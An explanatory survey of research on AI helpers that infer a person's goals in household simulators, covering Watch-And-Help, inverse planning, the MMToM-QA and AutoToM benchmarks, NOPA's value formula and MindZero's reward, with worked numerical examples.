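Baker and colleagues extended inverse planning to beliefs in 2017, using a task in which a student walks across a campus to choose a food truck. The trucks can move, and the student cannot see all of them at once. If the student walks past one truck, looks round a corner and comes back, they were probably hoping for a truck that was not there. To reach that conclusion, an observer has to infer the student's belief and desire together.

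Alice's false beliefs matter less in WAH's Watch phase, because she eventually finds each object and shows where she wants it. They matter much more if the helper has to infer her goal while she is still searching.

### How the two approaches compare

The network needs thousands of demonstrations labelled with the correct goals. Inverse planning can work without any, but someone has to provide a list of possible goals, a description of what each action does and a planner that behaves roughly as people do.

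Language models can now do some of this work. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used one to translate written instructions into a description that a planner could use. When they changed the rules of the gem mazes, for example so that each key opened a door of a different colour, the system could build a new description from the new instructions without further training. Across their tasks, its judgements matched people's more closely than the same language model's direct answers did.

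Inverse planning should, in principle, also handle WAH's mixed activities better, since its formula doesn't require a goal to belong to one activity. But it has to test many more goals. Alice's planner takes about 0.05 seconds per plan, so running it for each of those 5,543 combinations would take more than four and a half minutes for every step of the demonstration, while the network processes the whole demonstration once.

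This wait might be acceptable in the Watch phase, when the helper has a complete recording and Alice is not waiting for help. Considering fewer goals is more practical. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the observer proposes goals based on what it sees. In a game where someone spells words by stacking lettered blocks, an *i* on top of an *n* suggests "pink". NOPA, the helper for Online Watch-And-Help, similarly combines a network that proposes goals with a planner that checks them.

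Inverse planning also makes it easy for a helper to revise its inferred goal, because with Bayes' rule it only needs to multiply by one more likelihood for each new action. The WAH network makes its inference before the Help phase begins. If Alice then takes a wine glass back out of the dishwasher, her action is strong evidence that the helper has the wrong goal, but the network never uses it. Puig and colleagues suggest that helpers should learn from such corrections.

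### MMToM-QA: questions about an unfinished search

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests goal and belief inference in VirtualHome without asking the system to help. Its team included several of WAH's creators and used the same planner to generate the behaviour. The benchmark has 134 videos of a person looking for everyday objects, and 600 questions, half about goals and half about beliefs. With each question, the system gets part of a video and a written description of the apartment and the person's actions. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

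In one example, Emily walks past a wine glass on a kitchen table and continues to search. According to the text, there is a cupcake in the microwave, which she has not opened. She is more likely to want the cupcake, because she could already have picked up the glass. In another example, Jennifer is looking for a cupcake and is about to open a cabinet that does not contain one. The correct answer is that she thinks there is a cupcake in the cabinet.

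Jin and colleagues also built a system called BIP-ALM, which combines inverse planning with a language model. It converts the video and text into scene graphs and actions, then has the language model estimate how likely each action would be under each pair of goal and belief. These estimates replace the slow planner.

| Type of question | People | GPT-4V | BIP-ALM with Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
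| Belief, when the object is in the container | 95.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| Belief, when the object is not there | 96.7% | 13.0% | 68.0% |
| Goal, after the person closes a container without taking anything | 83.3% | 4.0% | 72.0% |
| All seven types | 93.0% | 44.0% | 76.7% |

GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model from 2023, scored far below chance on two types of question, so it was making a consistent mistake. It seems to have answered as if people know what is inside a closed container. When someone opened a cabinet and closed it again, the model usually chose an object inside the cabinet as the person's goal, even though the person had just left without taking that object.

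BIP-ALM's advantage comes partly from training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned its language model on 20,000 examples from 1,000 videos that the same planner had generated. Without this fine-tuning, the Llama 2 version scored 59.7%. Although BIP-ALM uses inverse planning, it still depends on data about how simulated people behave.

The way Jin and colleagues wrote the questions also favours inverse planning. They found the correct answers with a program that had access to the planner and ruled out any goal or belief that didn't fit the person's actions. However, people got 93% of the questions right without knowing about that program, so its answers seem reasonable. BIP-ALM also did just as well, scoring 77.0%, on another 120 questions about three real people controlling the character in two unfamiliar apartments.

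*MuMA-ToM* (2024), a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, criticizes MMToM-QA for covering everything in both the video and the text, which makes it hard to tell what a system learned from each. But people's accuracy fell to 82.5% with text alone and 68.9% with video alone, which suggests that the overlap is only partial. A bigger limitation for robotics is that BIP-ALM received the true outline of every object and the person's true pose, so errors in recognizing them could not affect its score.

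Choosing the better of two answers is also easier than deciding how to help. In one example, Elizabeth is looking for a water glass and opens the microwave. BIP-ALM estimates that she is 1.82 times as likely to do this if she thinks there is a glass inside as if she doesn't. With even priors, the probability that she thinks so is only 0.65. That is enough to choose the right answer, but a helper would have to decide whether to act on it, usually with many more than two possibilities to consider.

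### AutoToM: a language model builds the Bayesian model

Researchers had to decide in advance that BIP-ALM should reason about one person's goal and beliefs. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose which variables, such as goals and beliefs, to include. It starts with as few as possible and adds more only if its inference remains uncertain.

In one example, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she begins arranging them in a bouquet. Does she believe the roses are fresh?

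1. The language model extracts the facts from the story and proposes an initial set of variables: the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes.
2. It suggests possible values for the unknown variables and estimates the probabilities that connect them, such as how likely Kavya is to believe the roses are fresh if she hasn't seen the damage.
3. AutoToM combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. Here the result is 0.50 for each answer.
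4. It scores the result as −H − C, where H is the *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, and C is a small cost that rises with the number of variables. With two equally likely answers, H is 0.693. The cost is 0.04, so the score is −0.733, which is below the required −0.693.
5. It therefore adds Kavya's action and her goal, and calculates again. She wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses, which makes sense if she thinks they are fresh.

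If adding more variables doesn't help enough, AutoToM also considers earlier events, so it can use a short history for a simple question and a longer one for a search through several rooms.

The February 2025 version used GPT-4o as its language model. The table compares it with other systems on MMToM-QA and on average across five benchmarks about people's mental states.

| System | MMToM-QA | Average of five benchmarks |
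|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44.0% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro alone | 50.8% | 65.8% |
| BIP-ALM | 76.7% | – |
| AutoToM | 75.5% | 80.9% |
| AutoToM, with variables chosen by people | 79.8% | 82.7% |

On MMToM-QA, AutoToM nearly matched BIP-ALM, although it wasn't designed for that benchmark. Its greater flexibility is clearer on MuMA-ToM, which involves more than one person and includes conversations, where AutoToM scored 81.4% and BIP-ALM 33.9%. Choosing the variables by hand improved AutoToM's average score by less than two percentage points, so the language model's choices were usually good.

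A summary of the version published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 gives *AutoToM* an average of 82.4%, compared with 73.9% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. This lead is much smaller than the one over GPT-4o. All of these language models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so their scores are poor evidence of what a current model could do without a Bayesian framework.

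Two of AutoToM's weaknesses would matter in a household. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that the language model could estimate likelihoods badly when several possibilities were similar, and many household goals differ only by a plate or a fork. AutoToM also calls a language model several times for each question, which could be too slow for a helper that has to update its inference at every step. To avoid this delay, MindZero trains a language model to give its hypotheses and their probabilities directly.

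AutoToM also needs an accurate written account of what happened. When Ying and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o describe the scenes in their tests, the descriptions were so often wrong or incomplete that AutoToM could not reason from them reliably. Their own system avoided the problem by having a model identify the contents of one grid square at a time. This works in a maze drawn on a grid, which a furnished apartment lacks.

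## Planning the help once a goal has been inferred

A helper that has correctly inferred the goal "two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table" still has to decide what to fetch first, find it and stay out of Alice's way. In the original test, Puig and colleagues compared a helper that planned everything, one that learned part of the job by trial and error, and one that learned all of it that way. The planner helped most, and the fully learned helper helped no more than one that acted at random.

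### Choosing a placement, then carrying it out

All three helpers are hierarchical, like Alice's planner: a high-level part picks the next placement and a low-level part picks the actions.

Searching directly over actions would take far too long. The helper chooses from an average of 167 actions at each step, so there are about 4.7 million possible sequences of just three actions, which may not get it across the room. Four placements can be ordered in only 24 ways. Learning directly over actions is also hard because most sequences achieve nothing. For example, the helper can't take a plate out of a closed cabinet. An untrained helper therefore rarely completes anything and gets little feedback to learn from.

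| Helper | How it chooses a placement | How it finds the actions | Result on the main test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical planner | Tree search | Regression planning | Effective help |
| Hybrid | Learned network | Regression planning | Effective help |
| Fully learned | The same learned network | A second learned network | No better than random actions |
| Random | – | Picks any action | No significant difference from Alice alone |

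The hierarchical planner is essentially a copy of Alice's planner, but it uses the helper's observations of the home instead of hers. If the helper is in the living room while Alice is in the kitchen, she may know about a plate that the helper has not seen. Only the version given the true goal is also given Alice's next placement, which it removes from its own list.

The hybrid's network selects only a kind of object and a kind of location, such as "plate" and "dinner table". A program then picks a plate at random from those the helper believes are in the apartment, and regression planning finds the steps. The hierarchical planner compares particular plates, so it can favour a nearby one, which may be one reason it did better than the hybrid.

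Puig and colleagues also ran two oracles to estimate the best achievable performance. In the first, the helper knows the true goal and the location of every object. In the second, Alice also knows where everything is, so neither of them has to search. The second may be more realistic in one respect, because people usually know where things are kept in their own homes.

### Training the learned helpers

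The network that chooses placements receives 2 points whenever a goal predicate becomes true, whether the helper or Alice made the placement, and loses 0.1 for every step. Suppose a goal needs four placements and Alice would take 100 steps to make them alone. If the helper stood idle, its total would be 8 − 10 = −2. If it helped and they finished in 60 steps, its total would be 8 − 6 = 2. The whole gain comes from finishing sooner, so the helper gains nothing by making a placement itself unless that saves steps.

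This network first learned to do the tasks alone and then practised alongside Alice. In both stages, Puig and colleagues gave it the true goal and had a planner carry out its choices. It therefore never practised with a mistaken goal, although it has to work from an inferred goal in the test.

Puig and colleagues' code page divides the hybrid's training differently. In the first stage the helper teleports to its destination, and in the second it has to walk. The commands allow 100,000 episodes for each stage. Teleporting shortens the delay between choosing a placement and seeing the result, which probably makes it easier to learn which choices were good.

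The fully learned helper needs a second network to carry out the placements. At each step, this network chooses one of six kinds of action (open, close, grab, put, walk or follow) and a visible object to apply it to. If it chooses an impossible combination, such as opening a fork, the simulator does nothing. The network also learned to predict which objects were within reach, and Puig and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the training it needed.

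It trained alone in an apartment, on one placement at a time, in two stages:

1. For 100,000 episodes, it practised grabbing the right kind of object. Each episode ended as soon as it succeeded.
2. For another 26,000 episodes, it practised putting the object in the right place. It could reuse the grabbing skill from the first stage.

The agent received 10 points for grabbing the correct object or putting it in the correct place, and 0.05 for being close to the object or the destination. The smaller reward gives the agent some guidance early in training, before its first success.

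Puig and colleagues then combined the two networks, which they had trained separately. The network that chose placements had been trained only with a planner that could carry them out, and the network that carried them out had been trained without Alice in the apartment.

### Why the fully learned helper failed

On the main test set, the planner with the true goal did best apart from the oracles. With an inferred goal, both the planner and the hybrid helped Alice, and the planner was the strongest of the helpers that had to infer the goal. Puig and colleagues show the scores in charts and describe the ranking in the text, but they give an exact speedup there only for the mixed-activity goals.

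The hybrid and the fully learned helper use the same network to choose placements, so the difference between them comes from how they carry those placements out. Puig and colleagues found the chosen placements reasonable, but the fully learned helper usually failed at the last step of putting the object where it belonged. This can be worse than doing nothing, because Alice can't use a plate the helper is holding and may have to search for another.

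Puig and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The network may have had too little practice at putting things down, with about a quarter as many episodes as for grabbing. Putting may also be harder to learn. A helper that picks up a plate in the living room may not be able to see the dinner table, and the network receives only the objects in view and its own memory of earlier steps, while the planner keeps an explicit record of where everything might be.

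The planner has another large advantage because its designers gave it the simulator's rules. The network has to learn by trial and error, for example, that a cabinet must be opened before a plate can be taken out. The ranking is therefore good evidence that planning works in VirtualHome, where the rules are simple and exact, but weaker evidence about a real kitchen, where a drawer may stick and nobody has written down what every action does.

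The result also applies to only one fairly small network from 2020. Ten copies of the simulator could run 126,000 episodes in less than four days, even if every episode ran to the time limit. A longer training run would have been feasible and might have produced a helper that could put things down.

Still, the ThreeDWorld Transport Challenge produced a similar result. The system that learned to go directly from observations to actions did far worse than those that used a planner to choose the route. Both tests require long sequences of actions in which missing one step can make all the others useless.

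### Four ways to affect someone else's chores

Puig and colleagues give examples of several ways a helper made Alice faster or slower. They don't count how often each occurred, so it isn't clear which mattered most to the scores.

**Dividing the work.** In one episode, Alice and the helper both try to grab the same fork, and whoever arrives second has wasted the walk. Two copies of the same planner can easily make this mistake, because if they have the same goal and see the same objects, they are likely to choose the same fork. In another episode, the helper avoids the conflict by leaving Alice's next placement to her. A caption in Puig and colleagues' conference slides describes this as predicting her plan. However, the planner with the true goal doesn't have to predict her plan, because Alice's planner supplies it. A helper working with a real person would have to infer the plan by watching.

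**Revealing an object.** Alice is looking for wine to put in the fridge. The helper opens a cabinet with a bottle inside, and she walks over and takes it. The helper has saved her a search without moving anything. This works only if she is in the same room.

None of the helpers can deliberately show Alice where something is. The high-level part has to choose a placement, and "show Alice the wine" is not one. The planner opens a cabinet to get something out of it, and the random helper opens one by chance. To help this way deliberately, a helper would have to recognize that Alice doesn't know where the wine is and that she would see it if the cabinet were open.

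In another episode, the helper stands in Alice's path because its planner does not predict her route. Puig and colleagues attribute this to the same simplification that makes planning fast. They suggest that a better helper would reason about both placements and individual movements. Doing this for every possible movement would make the search enormous again, but a helper might avoid many collisions by predicting only Alice's next few steps.

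**Leaving a false belief.** The goal is to put two apples and a cupcake in the fridge. Alice has seen an apple in a cabinet, and the helper takes it while she is elsewhere. She still believes the apple is there, so she makes a wasted trip to the cabinet, even though the helper was right about the goal and chose a useful object.

After she reaches the cabinet, her planner would rule it out and consider other places where the apple might be. If the helper has already put the apple in the fridge and closed the door, she won't know until she looks inside, so she could search the apartment for an apple that is already where she wants it. A short message would prevent this, but agents in WAH can't send one.

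The wine and apple episodes depend on what Alice can see. Opening a cabinet helps if she is watching, but taking something out may mislead her if she isn't. The hierarchical planner tracks where objects might be but keeps no separate record of where Alice thinks they are, so it has no basis for deciding when to leave an apple for her or take one she hasn't noticed.

### Learned helpers since 2020

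Later researchers have mostly used learning to infer goals or choose what to do, and left the individual actions to a planner. When Puig and colleagues introduced O-WAH in 2023, they took the hierarchical planner as the best method from the original test. Every helper they compared planned its actions, including NOPA, whose neural network only proposes goals. In *MindZero* (2026), Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to infer the goal but reused the 2023 planner to decide how to help. The helpers that Du and colleagues compared on CHAIC share one module for carrying out actions and differ mainly in how they choose what to do.

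*Smart Help* had more success with a learned helper. Cao and colleagues trained it in AI2-THOR, another household simulator, to help with making breakfast, arranging a room and making coffee. The helper first learned from recordings to estimate the main agent's goal and abilities, then learned how to help by trial and error in the simulator. It outperformed the other helpers they tried.

Their network chooses from 373 actions. Picking up the bread and putting it in a particular place are separate actions, so the network has to learn when to do each, whereas a WAH placement covers both. But once it has chosen an action, a planner works out the detailed movements, as in the WAH hybrid. The result shows that a network can learn useful choices about helping, but not that the second WAH network could have learned to carry out a placement from start to finish.

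No one seems to have published a fully learned helper that succeeds on the original test. Anyone who wanted to try would first have to do some reconstruction, because the code page from Puig and colleagues provides a trained hybrid and a command for testing it, but lists no test command for the fully learned helper. Even retraining the hybrid may give different results from the paper's, because the published commands use a learning rate of 0.0001 and the paper gives 0.001.

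## Inferring and helping at the same time: Online Watch-And-Help

In Online Watch-And-Help (O-WAH), the helper sees no demonstration, so it has to infer Alice's goal while she is already working. Watching her uses up steps it could spend helping.

Suppose Alice needs 100 steps to lay a table alone, and a helper that knows the goal halves the remaining steps. If the helper works out the goal at step 10, the pair finishes at step 55, a speedup of 0.82. If it takes until step 40, they finish at step 70, a speedup of 0.43. Acting on a guess at step 1 could be faster than either, but a wrong guess could put the glasses in the wrong room. The helper therefore has to decide when to wait, when to act on incomplete evidence and how to undo a mistake.

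### A visible home and a hidden goal

Puig and colleagues describe O-WAH as a problem of mixed observability, because the home is fully visible but the goal is not. Alice can see into closed cupboards, so she walks straight to what she wants, and even her first steps are evidence of her goal.

Nobody tells the helper which of the five types of task she is doing. If she is laying a table, it also doesn't know at first how many objects she wants, which kinds, or where they should go.

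Puig and colleagues recorded 6,000 training episodes, in which the planner that plays Alice worked alone in five apartments. They also made a set of 300 to test how much a helper depends on training data. The 100 test episodes take place in two other apartments and last at most 250 steps each. The results are averages over three runs.

### Twenty guesses about what Alice wants

Their helper, NOPA (Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance), repeats the following loop.

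1. **Propose goals.** A neural network compares the home at the start of the episode with the home now, for example noting that there is one fork fewer in the dishwasher. It then draws 20 possible goals.
2. **Predict Alice's actions.** For each goal, a planner works out what she would do over the next 15 steps.
3. **Check the predictions.** When Alice acts, NOPA drops every guess whose plan doesn't include that action.
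4. **Help.** NOPA picks the most valuable thing to do, given the remaining guesses, and takes the first action towards it.
5. **Start again when necessary.** If no guesses are left, or 15 steps have passed, the network proposes another 20.

The network saves a lot of planning time. At the 0.05 seconds per plan that Alice's planner needed in the original test, checking all 661 goals would take about 33 seconds, while checking 20 would take one second. But the proposals have to be good, since 20 goals drawn at random would include the right one only about 3% of the time. NOPA can still help without the exact goal, because a guess with one extra fork may be right about everything else.

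The network receives only two snapshots of the home, not the sequence of events between them. It was trained on episodes in which Alice worked alone, and a helper changes the order of events. Comparing two snapshots makes the network less sensitive to that change. But a snapshot doesn't record who moved an object. If NOPA mistakenly puts an apple in the fridge, the network may treat the apple as evidence that Alice is putting groceries away. The check against her actions is the main protection against this error.

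In one episode, Alice is laying the kitchen table for three. At step 2 she is walking towards the dishwasher, and NOPA drops guesses involving apples and salmon, which are nearby but not in the dishwasher. At step 8 she takes out a fork. NOPA infers with confidence that she is laying a table for at least one person, and at step 9 it makes its first move, towards a plate. Which table she will use remains uncertain until step 10, when she heads for the kitchen table. Her later actions show that she wants three places.

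### The cost of dropping a guess outright

Inverse planning normally gives an unexpected action a low probability. NOPA gives it a probability of zero:

P(action | guess) = 1 if the action is in the guess's plan, and 0 if it is not.

Several guesses can share a goal but have different plans, so although the test either keeps or discards each guess, it gives a rough graded likelihood for each goal. Suppose 12 of the 20 guesses are about loading the dishwasher and 8 are about laying the table. Alice then does something that appears in 2 of the 12 dishwasher plans and 6 of the 8 table plans. Eight guesses remain, and six of them are about the table, so the probability that she is laying the table rises from 0.4 to 0.75. Bayes' rule gives the same answer with likelihoods of 2/12 and 6/8.

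It fails when few guesses share a goal, which is common with 20 guesses and 661 goals. If only one guess has the correct goal, and it has an independent 90% chance of surviving each action, its chance of surviving 15 actions is 21%. With graded likelihoods, one odd action would lower the goal's probability, and later actions could raise it again.

People also change their plans without changing their goals, like the maze character who turned back for a second key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method can keep the goal and replace only the plan, starting near the point where the person departed from the old one. It can also restore a goal it had discarded. NOPA drops the goal and the plan together, and the goal returns only if the network proposes it again.

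When NOPA draws new guesses, it checks them only against what Alice does next. If she has already walked past the fridge without changing anything, the two snapshots may no longer show that she did. The method in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* also generates new guesses as it goes, but it weighs each one against all the actions so far. In its word game, "pink" stops being a sensible guess once someone stacks a *t* on the *p*. In scenarios like this, people and the combined method were considerably more accurate than a program that only completed partial words. This supports NOPA's basic design of proposing goals quickly and then checking them with a planner.

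NOPA also cannot detect when none of its guesses fit. It only draws more from the same network, which was trained on only five types of task. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a system that helps a person steer a robot arm. A language model proposes goals, and the system gives more weight to those that match the person's joystick movements. If the movements match none of them, the robot returns full control to the person. In a study with 12 participants, the system reduced the time people spent steering the arm.

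### What a plate is worth

Once it has its guesses, NOPA considers three kinds of *subgoal*: placements that Alice may want at the end, situations she may pass through on the way, such as holding a plate, and the places where objects were at the start. The value of a subgoal *e* is

V(e) = p(e) × max(L_Alice − L_helper, 0) − L_helper − 5 × (added disturbance).

Here p(e) is the share of the remaining guesses that include *e*, while L_Alice and L_helper are the numbers of steps that each agent would need to achieve it. The first term is the expected number of steps saved, and the second is the helper's own effort. The last term penalizes moving the home further from its initial state, and becomes a bonus if the helper restores something. The general formula has a weight for each term, which Puig and colleagues set to 1, 1 and 5. (Their list of settings calls the last weight w_d, but the formula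 calls it w_m.)

If *e* appears in Alice's predicted next 15 steps, L_Alice is the step at which it first appears. If *e* appears only in a final goal, NOPA assumes she would take 100 steps.

Suppose Alice seems to be laying a table. The helper would need 12 steps each to place a plate and a wine glass, and Alice will place neither in her next 15 steps. Puig and colleagues define disturbance only as the difference between two states, so this example counts each misplaced object as 1.

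| | Plate on the table | Wine glass on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that include it | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Expected steps saved | 0.9 × 88 = 79.2 | 0.15 × 88 = 13.2 |
| Helper's steps | −12 | −12 |
| Disturbance | −5 | −5 |
| Value | 62.2 | −3.8 |

NOPA fetches the plate. Once it is carrying the plate and is halfway to the table, the plate is already out of place and only six steps remain, so the value rises to 0.9 × 94 − 6 = 78.6. A small change in the helper's guesses is then less likely to make it abandon the job.

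The value is much more sensitive to the estimate of Alice's steps, because NOPA uses the lowest estimate among the guesses. If one of the 18 guesses has her putting the plate down at step 14, the saving shrinks to two steps and the value drops to −15.2, even if the other 17 have her doing it much later. Using the lowest estimate stops the helper from competing for an object that Alice is about to fetch, but it also means that one bad guess can stop the helper from fetching something useful.

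### Waiting, handing over and putting back

The subgoals include objects' initial placements. If an object is still where it started, that subgoal takes no steps and changes nothing, so its value is zero. If every other option has a negative value, as the wine glass did, the helper stands still. How sure the helper must be before acting depends on the distance. The table gives the break-even probability for a placement that NOPA estimates would take Alice 100 steps.

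| Helper's steps | Probability above which it acts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 11% |
| 12 | 19% |
| 20 | 31% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 40 | 75% |

At 48 steps, the helper won't act even if it is certain.

These thresholds are lower than one might expect from a helper designed to be cautious, but acting on a weak guess can be sensible if the possible saving is large. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of helping someone whose goal is unclear. The first helper, which NOPA resembles more closely, minimized the expected cost of reaching the goal and acted confidently even when it was very unsure what the goal was. The second averaged its behaviour over the possible goals and was less confident.

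**Handing over.** Suppose the helper is holding a plate near Alice. In ten of its guesses about her goal, the plate belongs on the kitchen table, in eight it belongs on the coffee table, and in two it isn't needed. The helper predicts that Alice will be holding the plate at step 12 and will put it down at step 15. It could reach Alice or the cupboard the plate came from in two steps, or either table in seven.

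| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hand it to Alice | 0.9 × (12 − 2) − 2 | 7.0 |
| Put it back in the cupboard | 0 − 2 + 5 | 3.0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Put it on the kitchen table | 0.5 × (15 − 7) − 7 | −3.0 |
| Put it on the coffee table | 0.4 × (15 − 7) − 7 | −3.8 |

Handing Alice the plate is the best choice because she holds it in both versions of her plan, so the helper can be useful without knowing which table she wants. Puig and colleagues also saw a handover when the destination was clear. Alice was standing next to the fridge, so giving her the apple was quickest.

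The handover doesn't always score highest. If Alice would put the plate down more than 15 steps from now, NOPA uses 100 steps instead, which makes the kitchen table worth 0.5 × 93 − 7 = 39.5. The helper would then take the plate there, even though it is the wrong table half the time. The formula leaves out the steps Alice would lose by fetching the plate from the wrong table.

In another episode, the helper picks up a fork and then infers that Alice needs no more forks. Returning it saves her no steps, so the first term is zero, but it reduces the disturbance by one. The value is therefore 5 − L_helper, and with the counting used here, the helper returns the fork only if it can do so in fewer than five steps. Otherwise it holds the fork until a more useful action is available.

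In Online Watch-And-Help, handovers and returns matter only for their effect on speed. *HINT-Plan* (2026), which also uses VirtualHome, treats two similar jobs as tasks in their own right. In one, the robot delivers an item near where it predicts the person is going. In the other, it returns a misplaced item to storage while avoiding the objects and places the person is likely to need.

### How much each part contributed

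When the main agent was a planner, NOPA's speedup was lower than the oracle's 1.29 but higher than that of every other helper that wasn't given the goal. Puig and colleagues show the other speedups in a chart, without exact figures in the text.

| Helper | How it differs from NOPA | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single guess | Always acts on the network's most likely goal, as the best helper in the original test did | Lower speedup, with a larger gap after training on 300 episodes |
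| Majority vote | Makes NOPA's guesses, then takes the most common first action from its plans for them | Lower speedup |
| Random proposals | Draws its 20 goals at random | Much less accurate goal inference |
| No inverse planning | Doesn't check its guesses against Alice's actions | Significantly lower speedup |
| No penalty for disturbance | Sets the last weight to 0 | Marginally lower speedup and 11.2% more unnecessary changes |

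Comparing NOPA with majority vote is the best test of the value formula because both use the same goal inference. If 11 of 20 plans start with a walk to the fridge, the majority-vote helper walks to the fridge, however little that might save. NOPA's advantage must therefore come from how it chooses actions.

Checking the guesses helps mainly by making NOPA accurate earlier. In the episode with the kitchen table, NOPA reached a fairly high accuracy much sooner than the version without the check, which became that accurate only after Alice had changed more of the home. The single-guess helper fell further behind after 300 training episodes, which fits this explanation, because a poorly trained network makes more bad guesses and the check gives NOPA more evidence for rejecting them. NOPA and Alice share a planner, which probably exaggerates the benefit of the check.

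Without the penalty for disturbance, the helper stops putting things back and also has more reason to make speculative trips. The break-even probability for an object 12 steps away falls from 19% to 14%, so some of the 11.2% may come from objects that the complete version would never have touched.

Puig and colleagues found the same ranking when people controlled Alice, in a small trial that a later section covers.

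### Helping by keeping options open

One baseline in the 2023 experiments borrows the idea of *empowerment*, the person's influence over what happens next, instead of inferring their goal. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase it. In a simple grid, they calculated it as the logarithm of the number of states the person's actions could lead to. Someone who is boxed in can reach only one state, so their empowerment is log 1, or zero. If moving a crate lets them reach eight, their empowerment rises to log 8, and the assistant doesn't need to know which of the eight they want.

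Du and colleagues tested this with a simulated person trapped by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in those successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
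| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Increases empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither made further progress. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure but was slower. In the centre, the person took almost twice as many steps with it as with an assistant whose short list of candidate goals included the right one.

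O-WAH is poorly suited to showing the strengths of such a method. Alice can normally finish by herself and never gets trapped, and the score is higher when the task is finished faster. All the test goals come from the same five types of task as the training goals, so a helper that infers goals is unlikely to have the wrong list of possible goals. Opening a cupboard for Alice could spare her a search in the original test, but here it saves one step at most.

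The baseline is also only a loose adaptation, since it doesn't calculate empowerment. At each step it draws random goals, predicts a plan for each, and pursues the subgoal that appears in the most plans. If all 661 goals are equally likely to be drawn, about 19 of every 20 draws will involve loading the dishwasher or filling the fridge, even if Alice is carrying chips to the coffee table. The baseline's low speedup is good evidence for Puig and colleagues' conclusion that a helper in O-WAH should pay attention to what she is doing, but much weaker evidence that a helper that actually maximized her empowerment would do badly.

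In a home with several people, keeping one person's options open can reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to similar grid worlds and trained the assistant to increase only its user's empowerment. In 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the test condition, the bystander lost some control over what happened. O-WAH has no bystander, so a helper's score would not drop if it filled the kitchen with plates while someone else was trying to cook.

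### Full visibility and weights set by hand

O-WAH is much easier than helping in a real home because it assumes that everyone can see everything. When Alice walks to a cabinet, NOPA can assume that she wants something in it. If she couldn't see inside, NOPA would also have to infer where she thought things were. With 20 possible goals and ten possible locations for one missing object, it would have 200 combinations to check instead of 20.

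Full visibility also lets Alice see every object move, so a helper can't cause the false beliefs it could in the original test. Puig and colleagues planned to extend NOPA to homes that the agents can only partly see.

*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) works on part of this problem in VirtualHome. A person leaves a tidy home, comes back to find it in disarray and takes a quick walk through it. A robot follows and tries to infer what the person now believes about the home, using only its own perception. The scenario lasts about 60 seconds, far less time than laying a table takes, partly because simulator errors limited scenarios to around five actions. But NOPA would need this kind of inference to help someone who hasn't seen where everything is.

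The other main limit is that people set the weights in the value formula by hand. NOPA updates its guesses as it watches Alice, but not how readily it acts on them. It would take the same risks for someone who doesn't mind a misplaced fork as for someone who hates having their kitchen rearranged.

The weights also don't follow from the benchmark's score. Speedup ignores how far the helper walks, yet the formula counts each of the helper's steps the same as one of Alice's. Most people would probably be happy for a robot to walk 50 steps if that saved them 20, but with the present weights NOPA would stay where it was.

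Changing one weight can have unintended effects. Raising the penalty for disturbance from 5 to 20 would make NOPA more careful, because it would need 36% confidence, instead of 19%, before fetching an object 12 steps away. But returning any object to its original place would then be worth 20 minus the number of steps it takes. The published algorithm makes no exception for objects that Alice has moved on purpose, so a helper with no higher-value action available might start clearing the table while she was still setting it.

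## Using language models to infer the goal online

Puig and colleagues trained NOPA's network to propose goals using thousands of recordings in which the goal was known, but activity in real kitchens doesn't come with such labels. A language model might manage without them because it already has some knowledge of which objects go together, although small models do poorly without further training. In *MindZero*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained small models to infer goals without ever giving them the correct answer.

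### Rewarding guesses that explain the actions

At each step, the model receives a description of the apartment and of what Alice has done. It lists several possible goals and gives each a probability. During training, a separate scorer estimates how likely Alice's actions would be if she had each goal, and how plausible each goal is in itself. These are the likelihood and the prior from Bayes' rule. The model's reward is

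R = Σ qᵢ log(P(actions | goalᵢ) × P(goalᵢ)) − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the probability the model gave to goal i. The first part is higher when the model favours plausible goals that explain what Alice did. The second part, including its minus sign, is the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its bets. AutoToM counts entropy against an answer, whereas here it earns a bonus.

In the earlier example, where Alice carries a plate two steps towards the table, likelihood times prior was 0.32 for laying the table and 0.02 for loading the dishwasher. The table shows the reward for three possible answers, using natural logarithms.

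| Laying the table / loading the dishwasher | First part | Bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | −2.526 | 0.693 | −1.833 |
| 94% / 6% | −1.306 | 0.227 | −1.079 |
| 100% / 0% | −1.139 | 0 | −1.139 |

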